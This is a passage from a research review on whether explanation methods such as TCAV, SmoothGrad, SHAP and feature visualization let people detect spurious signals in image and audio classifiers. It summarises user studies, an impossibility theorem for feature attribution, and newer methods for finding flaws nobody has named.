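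One remedy is to let software propose the concepts so that the user doesn't have to. ACE, a method that Kim co-developed in 2019, cuts images into segments, groups similar segments and treats each group as a concept for TCAV. Adebayo and colleagues checked whether its segmentation step would isolate the planted signals. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. This rules out ACE for the blur, but the result for the tag is less conclusive, because a quarter of the tagged images might still supply enough segments to form a group. Adebayo and colleagues report only the segmentation results, not what ACE would have shown the user.

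Concept discovery has since worked on audio. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) looked for sounds that recur in the parts of a recording that an explanation marks as important, and people then reviewed the list. The method reliably uncovered shortcuts, such as a classifier that used laughter to predict applause. However, laughter is easy to recognise once someone hears it in isolation, which makes it more like the tag than the blur.

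### What 200 people recommended

In the second half of the 2022 paper, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They reused the five-point scale and dog-breed classification task from the earlier study of 54 people. This time they told one group about possible spurious signals, but not the other. They also added a control condition, missing from the earlier study, in which participants saw only the model's predictions.

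The table gives the median ratings. An asterisk marks a result that the paper reports as statistically significant, presumably compared with the control condition in the same column.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influence functions | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
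| Control (predictions only) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who used TCAV and had been told about possible signals rejected the spurious model, with a median of 2 compared with 4 in the control condition. This fits the measurements, in which TCAV detected a visible signal that the user had named. However, the paper's text doesn't list the concepts participants saw. If the planted signal was among them, participants only had to notice its high score, and even those who had been told nothing received a strong hint.

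SmoothGrad users gave the spurious model a 3 whether or not they knew about possible signals. One possible explanation comes from the false-alarm results, where SmoothGrad maps for dog photographs with a tag resembled the ideal map almost as closely for the normal model (0.73) as for the spurious model (0.76). Knowing about the tag therefore wouldn't have made the maps much more informative.

According to Adebayo and colleagues, none of the methods was effective for participants who had not been told what to look for, because none led them to reject the spurious model conclusively. A rating of 3 is not a rejection, but the explanations did make these participants more cautious about the model. The median rating with each of the three explanations was one point below the control condition, and the paper marks all three results as significant.

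It is less clear that they became cautious because they had noticed the signal. With influence functions, the normal model also received a 3, so participants may have trusted every model less. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal model received a 4 and the spurious one a 3, as you would expect if some participants had noticed something, but the paper doesn't report whether this difference is significant. The informed participants who saw only predictions rated the spurious model one point higher than the normal one. That can hardly be a sign that they detected the signal, and it suggests that a one-point difference between medians may mean little.

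The ratings alone can't show whether participants noticed a model's bias. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) found that users judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Participants in the study by Adebayo and colleagues also gave reasons, which might have helped, but their paper reports only the ratings.

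Sixt and colleagues therefore asked a more direct question. They generated pictures of two kinds of abstract animal that differ in the position of their legs, and made colour and body shape partly predictive of the kind. Then 240 participants judged which attributes mattered to the model. Some saw concepts that software had discovered, some saw counterfactuals (versions of a picture altered to change the model's output), and the rest saw only a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the model's output. Participants did better with the grid than with the discovered concepts. Those who saw counterfactuals did about as well overall as those who saw the grid, and better on some attributes. This supports the pessimistic reading of the 2022 results, and the task doesn't depend on anyone's standards for deployment. However, the study didn't include attribution maps or training point ranking.

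### The reply by Cardozo and colleagues

The most direct challenge to the 2022 paper came later that year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, whose subtitle begins "Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective". In it, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues argued that the earlier paper's three measures are hard to interpret and can't be compared across families of explanation.

To show this, they invented two sets of heat maps for a toy task in which a stripe was the spurious signal. The ideal maps highlighted the stripe for the spurious model and the object for the normal one. The random maps were pure noise.

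| Heat maps | Known-signal detection | Cause for concern | False alarm | Accuracy of a trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.823 |
| Random | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.512 |

On the three original measures, noise scores almost as well as a perfect explanation. The ideal maps also have a cause-for-concern score high enough to count as a complete failure.

This is a serious objection to the measures, but it may not apply to the published numbers. Adebayo and colleagues report that two images of random noise have an SSIM below 0.00023, while Cardozo and colleagues obtained 0.996. Scaling probably explains the difference. If the pixel values are small compared with the range the user assumes, the constants in the SSIM formula push the score towards 1 whatever the images show. With different scaling, the 2022 measures would have separated noise from a good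 map. The comparison shows that an SSIM score means little unless the paper also gives the score of a random map under the same settings.

The last column of the table contains the alternative that Cardozo and colleagues proposed, the Explainer Divergence Score. They replace the person with a classifier that receives an explanation and guesses whether it came from a spurious or a normal model. The idea comes from information theory. For an ideally trained classifier, the average loss in bits is

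$$\text{loss}\approx 1-D_{\text{JS}}(P_{\text{spu}},P_{\text{norm}})$$

where $P_{\text{spu}}$ and $P_{\text{norm}}$ are the distributions of explanations from the two kinds of model. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\text{JS}}$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers fell short of this ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues used plain accuracy as the score, with 0.5 for guessing.

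The signals were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image, and the images came from two sets of computer-generated shapes. For each signal, the researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30. Its accuracy ranged from 0.72 to 1.00 for heat maps made with Integrated Gradients, from 0.68 to 0.89 for influential training examples, and from 0.57 to 0.74 for extracted concepts.

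The classifier often succeeded on images without the signal, the situation that the cause-for-concern measure represents. On one of the two image sets, its accuracy with heat maps was at least 0.98 even for clean images from classes that had never carried the signal. Explanations of a spurious model can therefore differ systematically from those of normal models even on images that nobody would think to check. Cardozo and colleagues tested the classifier on models that were not used to train it, so chance differences between individual models can't explain this result, though they might explain the cause-for-concern scores of 2022.

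The engineer still couldn't use the method. To train such a classifier, she would need dozens of models known to rely on the tag and dozens known not to, which she could produce only if she already suspected the tag. Cardozo and colleagues trained and tested each classifier on the same signal, so their results don't show that a classifier trained on squares would recognise a model that relies on stripes. The spurious models were also trained on different data from the normal ones, and the classifier may have detected some other effect of that difference. Chest X-rays also vary far more than hearts and ovals on a plain background.

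Cardozo and colleagues concede that people often can't see the information. Their heat maps for clean images from unaffected classes "do not show any obvious signal that a human could use". Their results contradict the claim that explanations contain no trace of an unknown signal, but not the finding that people fail to detect it.

They recommended research into ways to extract the hidden information. A recent attempt to read maps automatically, without specifying a signal to look for, had little success. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two classifiers on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford, and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each of 303,768 decisions per model, they measured how strongly the GradCAM map concentrated on the chest. If the engineer's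 hope is right, the classifiers should make more errors when the map highlights the corner of the image.

Chapagai and colleagues measured how much each map concentrated on the chest. When they calibrated an error detector at the first hospital, adding this measure to the model's own confidence raised the detector's score by at most 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Among decisions of equal confidence, one classifier made slightly more errors at the first hospital when its maps concentrated on the chest, but fewer in Hanoi. The researchers were looking for individual mistakes rather than reliance on a planted signal, and their measure would miss a shortcut inside the chest. It would register a hospital tag in the corner, but a map that stayed clear of the corner was poor evidence that a diagnosis was correct.

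## What attribution scores cannot show, and other ways to find hidden flaws

The experiments with planted signals do not settle whether a better attribution method would have exposed those signals. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, with Kim as last author, give a partly negative answer in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024). They prove that for a family of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a feature's score need not contain any information about how the model responds when that feature changes.

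### The impossibility theorem

The theorem covers methods with two properties, which their supporters usually present as reasons to trust them. One is completeness, the requirement that the scores add up to the difference in output from the baseline, here an average over a baseline μ:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f,x)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

Here $\Phi_j$ is the score of feature *j*, and the baseline may be a single image or, as with SHAP, the whole training set. The other property, linearity, applies to models whose output is a sum of functions, one for each feature. In such a model, feature *j* must get the score it would get if its function $f_j$ were the entire model.

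Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an explanation as a hypothesis test. Suppose the engineer picks one pixel of the hospital tag. Her null hypothesis is that the pneumonia score stays constant when the pixel's value changes by up to δ, and the alternative is that the score changes in some particular way. She sees only the attribution scores and decides whether to reject the null hypothesis. Specificity is the probability that she keeps it when the model ignores the pixel, and sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when the model uses the pixel. Both are worst-case figures, the lowest probability over all models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem states that

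$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

If a user ignored the attribution scores and tossed a coin, sensitivity and specificity would both be 0.5. If she always raised the alarm, sensitivity would be 1 and specificity 0. The two add up to 1 in both cases, and no method of reading the scores can guarantee a higher sum.

The proof constructs models to order. Choose any behaviour within δ of the pixel's present value, and build a model that depends on this pixel alone, behaves as chosen inside that range and continues in straight-line pieces outside it. By linearity and completeness, the pixel's score is

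$$\Phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

The chosen behaviour fixes the first term. The second term also depends on the model's output far from *x*, which the builder can adjust until the score equals any number. So two models can have the same score for this pixel and zero for all others, even though one uses the pixel near *x* and the other ignores it there. The engineer sees identical explanations, so she rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability *p* for both. Her specificity is then at most 1 − *p* and her sensitivity at most *p*.

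A model with one feature shows this in numbers. Let the baseline be uniform between −1 and 1 and the input be *x* = 0. The model *f(x) = x* outputs 0 at this input and 0 on average, so its attribution is 0, although the output rises whenever *x* rises. Now take

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } |x|\le 0.2\\ -3.125\,(|x|-0.2) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This model outputs 0 everywhere near the input, but its average output is −1, so the attribution is 0 − (−1) = 1. Someone who takes a score of zero to mean "unused" and a high score to mean "important" misreads both models.

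### How far the theorem reaches

The guarantee fails only in the worst case, over a class of models rich enough to contain the constructed ones. Neural networks of moderate size form such a class, but training may never produce a classifier that depends on one pixel. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study the average case, using models of the form $ax^n-x$ with *a* drawn from a normal distribution. They check whether the sign of the attribution matches the direction the output moves. For suitable baselines, the sign is wrong in 25% to 50% of cases.

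The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which uses no baseline. For small enough changes to a feature, the gradient distinguishes the two hypotheses perfectly. This doesn't help the engineer much, because removing a tag is a large change.

The theorem also requires the baseline to have some weight outside the range of changes in question. It therefore doesn't apply when the engineer uses a black baseline and asks what would happen if a tag pixel turned black. In that case, Integrated Gradients would give her the exact answer if the model only added up separate contributions from each pixel. Real networks combine pixels, so she can't count on an exact answer.

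### Experiments on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave better than the worst case, using five tabular datasets, including credit applications and wines, and three image datasets (handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks on each dataset and took 20 test examples. They established the ground truth by moving one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recording the output. They then checked whether they could tell from an attribution's sign which direction raised the output, and from its size whether the output was sensitive to the feature.

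SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, perhaps because networks trained on simple tabular data are nearly linear. On images, no method clearly beat guessing.

The image result is weaker evidence against attribution methods than it seems, because each feature was a single pixel, while a hospital tag covers many. Still, the theorem allows errors like the false alarms of 2022.

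### Querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then putting it to the model directly. To find out whether the output depends on a pixel, the engineer can try *n* random values for it and raise the alarm if the output ever changes by more than ε. If the output can change at most *L* times as fast as the pixel, this test never raises a false alarm, and

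$$\text{sensitivity}=1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

With *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of exposing the dependence, so five queries expose it 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For ten watermark pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries give a sensitivity above 90%.

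The engineer still has to name the pixels, just as she would have to name the tag to compute the spurious score of 2022.

### Pictures of what a unit responds to

Feature visualization could help raise a first suspicion, because it needs no test image and no named concept. It synthesizes an image that activates one unit of the network as strongly as possible. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann, Kim and colleagues tested whether such images show how the network processes real photographs. They first built a small circuit into Inception-V1 that made the visualizations show arbitrary pictures, such as the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A dishonest developer could use this trick to mislead an auditor. They then examined the unmodified network. If a visualization for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly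 the same units as cat photographs do. In the first two thirds of the layers, its activations were about as different from those of cat photographs as the activations of photographs from other classes were. The similarity rose in the later layers, so the visualizations aren't meaningless, but an engineer couldn't rely on one to confirm that a model does not use the tag.

### Finding flaws that nobody named

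Methods for detecting bias in medical images often look for a single type of bias and rely on prior knowledge of it, according to *Mask of Truth*. Several projects from 2025 and 2026 try to detect bias without that knowledge.

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) automatically groups a whole dataset's attribution maps by similarity. If many pneumonia maps highlight a corner of the image, they form a cluster, and a person can inspect a few clusters instead of thousands of maps. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy under harsh conditions. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images for training and validation, and the spurious signal matched the class in up to 98% of the images, leaving as few as eight training images in each group that broke the pattern. SpRAy performed poorly with this imbalance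 and with complex signals such as a person's gender. It doesn't require anyone to name the signal beforehand, but someone must recognise a cluster as suspicious, and Delzer and Bender knew all the signals in advance.

They also compared five ways of correcting a biased model. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others, and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) was the most consistent. They had both co-written an earlier paper on CFKD, so this isn't an independent endorsement.

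*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which software alters an image just enough to change the classifier's answer, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed too. Suppose a classifier relies on a tag in X-rays to detect pneumonia, and the software changes its answer from "pneumonia" to "healthy" by erasing the tag. A doctor could use medical knowledge to tell that the patient still has pneumonia, without ever suspecting the tag. The altered X-ray then joins the training data with its original label, and the classifier trains again.

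On synthetic images of squares, where the background brightness was the spurious signal, average accuracy across the four combinations of class and signal rose from 51.1% to 94.5%. On tissue images from two hospitals with different colour casts, it rose from 55.3% to 78.7%. However, in most experiments the teacher was another neural network, trained on data without the artificial correlation. The researchers could provide that data only because they knew the signal. A human teacher was tested only on the squares, and did nearly as well as the network. This shows a person can do the judging, but a bright background is far easier to see than a subtle difference between scanners. The results also depend on the image generator. With three alternative generators, accuracy on the hospital images never rose above the original 55.3%.

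Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, let people edit the model's concepts. A concept bottleneck model, a design Kim helped introduce in 2020, first scores an image for understandable concepts and then predicts the class from those scores. Six computer science students reviewed the concepts of such models and marked the suspicious ones. The models' tasks included telling waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background usually matched the kind of bird.

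The students were not told which concepts were spurious, but like the informed participants in 2022, they knew there was something to find. Their instructions described a wolf classifier that relied on snow and said that the list of text concepts included potentially spurious ones. When the concepts were image patches, two students who examined the same model agreed on 97.9% of them for the birds and 82.4% for a task with cats and dogs. When the concepts were described in words, agreement fell to 51.4% and 44.8%.

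Removing the marked concepts was not always enough. The table gives accuracy on the group of bird pictures that each model handled worst:

| Model | Original | After removal | After removal and special retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-patch concepts | 71.9% | 74.4% | 79.4% |
| Text concepts | 25.8% | 13.9% | 51.9% |

The retraining gives more weight to pictures that break the spurious pattern and alters many of the other pictures. The results for text concepts varied widely between sessions. Every model in the study had a known bias, so the experiment can't show how many harmless concepts the students would have marked in an unbiased model.

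Other projects use software to suggest which concepts a model may be wrongly relying on. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from a classifier's mistakes. If the classifier misses pneumonia in an X-ray without the tag, a correction that raises the pneumonia score tends to activate the tag concept. If it wrongly reports pneumonia in a healthy patient whose X-ray has the tag, the correction tends to suppress that concept. The method ranks concepts by this pattern and needs only ordinary class labels. The engineer would still need X-rays on which her model fails, and these may be scarce if all her X-rays come from the same hospitals as the training data.

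*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses an AI agent that proposes hypotheses about a classifier, tests them in experiments and revises them until it is confident. The agent's instructions describe kinds of bias, including spurious ones, but the agent has to find the particular bias itself. *DEXTER* (2025) generates images and text to explain what drives a classifier's predictions for a class. None of the five most important features for one classifier's "dog sled" class included a sled. In the accompanying study, 100 people judged how well the images matched what the classifier attended to, which is easier than finding a flaw that nobody has pointed out.

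The audio method of Bolaños and colleagues exposed three of the four shortcuts their classifiers had learned. For the fourth, wind behind birdsong, it produced only "continuous sound". The researchers had chosen these shortcuts and knew which words to expect. But for a classifier trained on applause without laughter, the method produced two concepts they hadn't planned, "crowd noise" and "beep". Of the 30 applause clips, 21 had labels for crowd sounds and 15 had labels for music, which can sound like a beep when cut off abruptly. This is close to what the engineer needs, although finding crowd noise in the clips doesn't prove that the classifier depends on it.

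### When explanations help people, and when they mislead

In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) concludes that attribution maps are enough to identify bias in simple settings, such as the husky and wolf experiment that Fel helped to run, but are ineffective in complex ones. Fel suggests this is because the maps show which parts of an image a model uses but not what it detects there. If a map highlighted a patient's shoulder, an engineer couldn't tell from it whether the model had detected a bone or the scanner's contrast.

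For classifiers that work on tabular data, the form of the explanation matters too. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports studies with 818 non-experts, who saw charts of how much features such as age had affected a biased model's decision. The better people understood the charts, the less they trusted the models, which is the desired effect. But the studies also asked people how biased they thought the models were, which hinted that the models might be biased.

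Explanations can also lead people to support a flawed model. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes an online experiment with three versions of each explanation, which differed in how much trust-raising material they contained. As the title indicates, the added material led to support that the model didn't deserve. The researchers asked open questions about performance and fairness, then searched the answers for signs that participants had noticed discrimination by race or gender. This is closer to finding an unknown flaw, since participants had to name the problem themselves, though the word "fairness" hinted at what to look for.

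Trials with clinicians have mostly tested whether explanations improve diagnoses. In one trial reviewed in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The last increase was not statistically significant. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* likewise found no gain in accuracy from explanations among 116 clinicians. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a later study with 76 dermatologists, found that explanations raised accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%, but 20 of the dermatologists did worse with them.

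A doctor who corrects more wrong predictions might also be more likely to notice that a model relies on a tag, but these trials didn't measure that. A model with a hidden shortcut can give correct diagnoses in the hospital where the trial takes place. Explanations that made doctors agree with it more often would then raise their accuracy, even though the flaw remained.

### Kim's later proposals

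Kim's proposals since the 2022 experiments require more from both the methods and the models. Querying a model repeatedly provides a guarantee but can be slow, and Bilodeau and colleagues consider finding faster methods with guarantees a major open problem.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore a model, not to confirm conclusions about it. They advise developers of new visualization methods to run the similarity test, and users to look at real images from the dataset as well. They add that even visualizations and real images together may be unreliable, because a developer can manipulate which real images activate a unit most.

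Their more ambitious proposal is to build networks whose structure makes explanations reliable. They write that "explaining completely black-box systems may sometimes be more than we can hope for". Their own theory shows that building such networks would be difficult. Knowing which inputs produce a unit's highest and lowest outputs generally isn't enough to predict its output for other inputs, even if the unit is known to be convex (its graph only curves upwards). Among the kinds of function they examined, only constant functions and straight lines with a single input allowed exact predictions.
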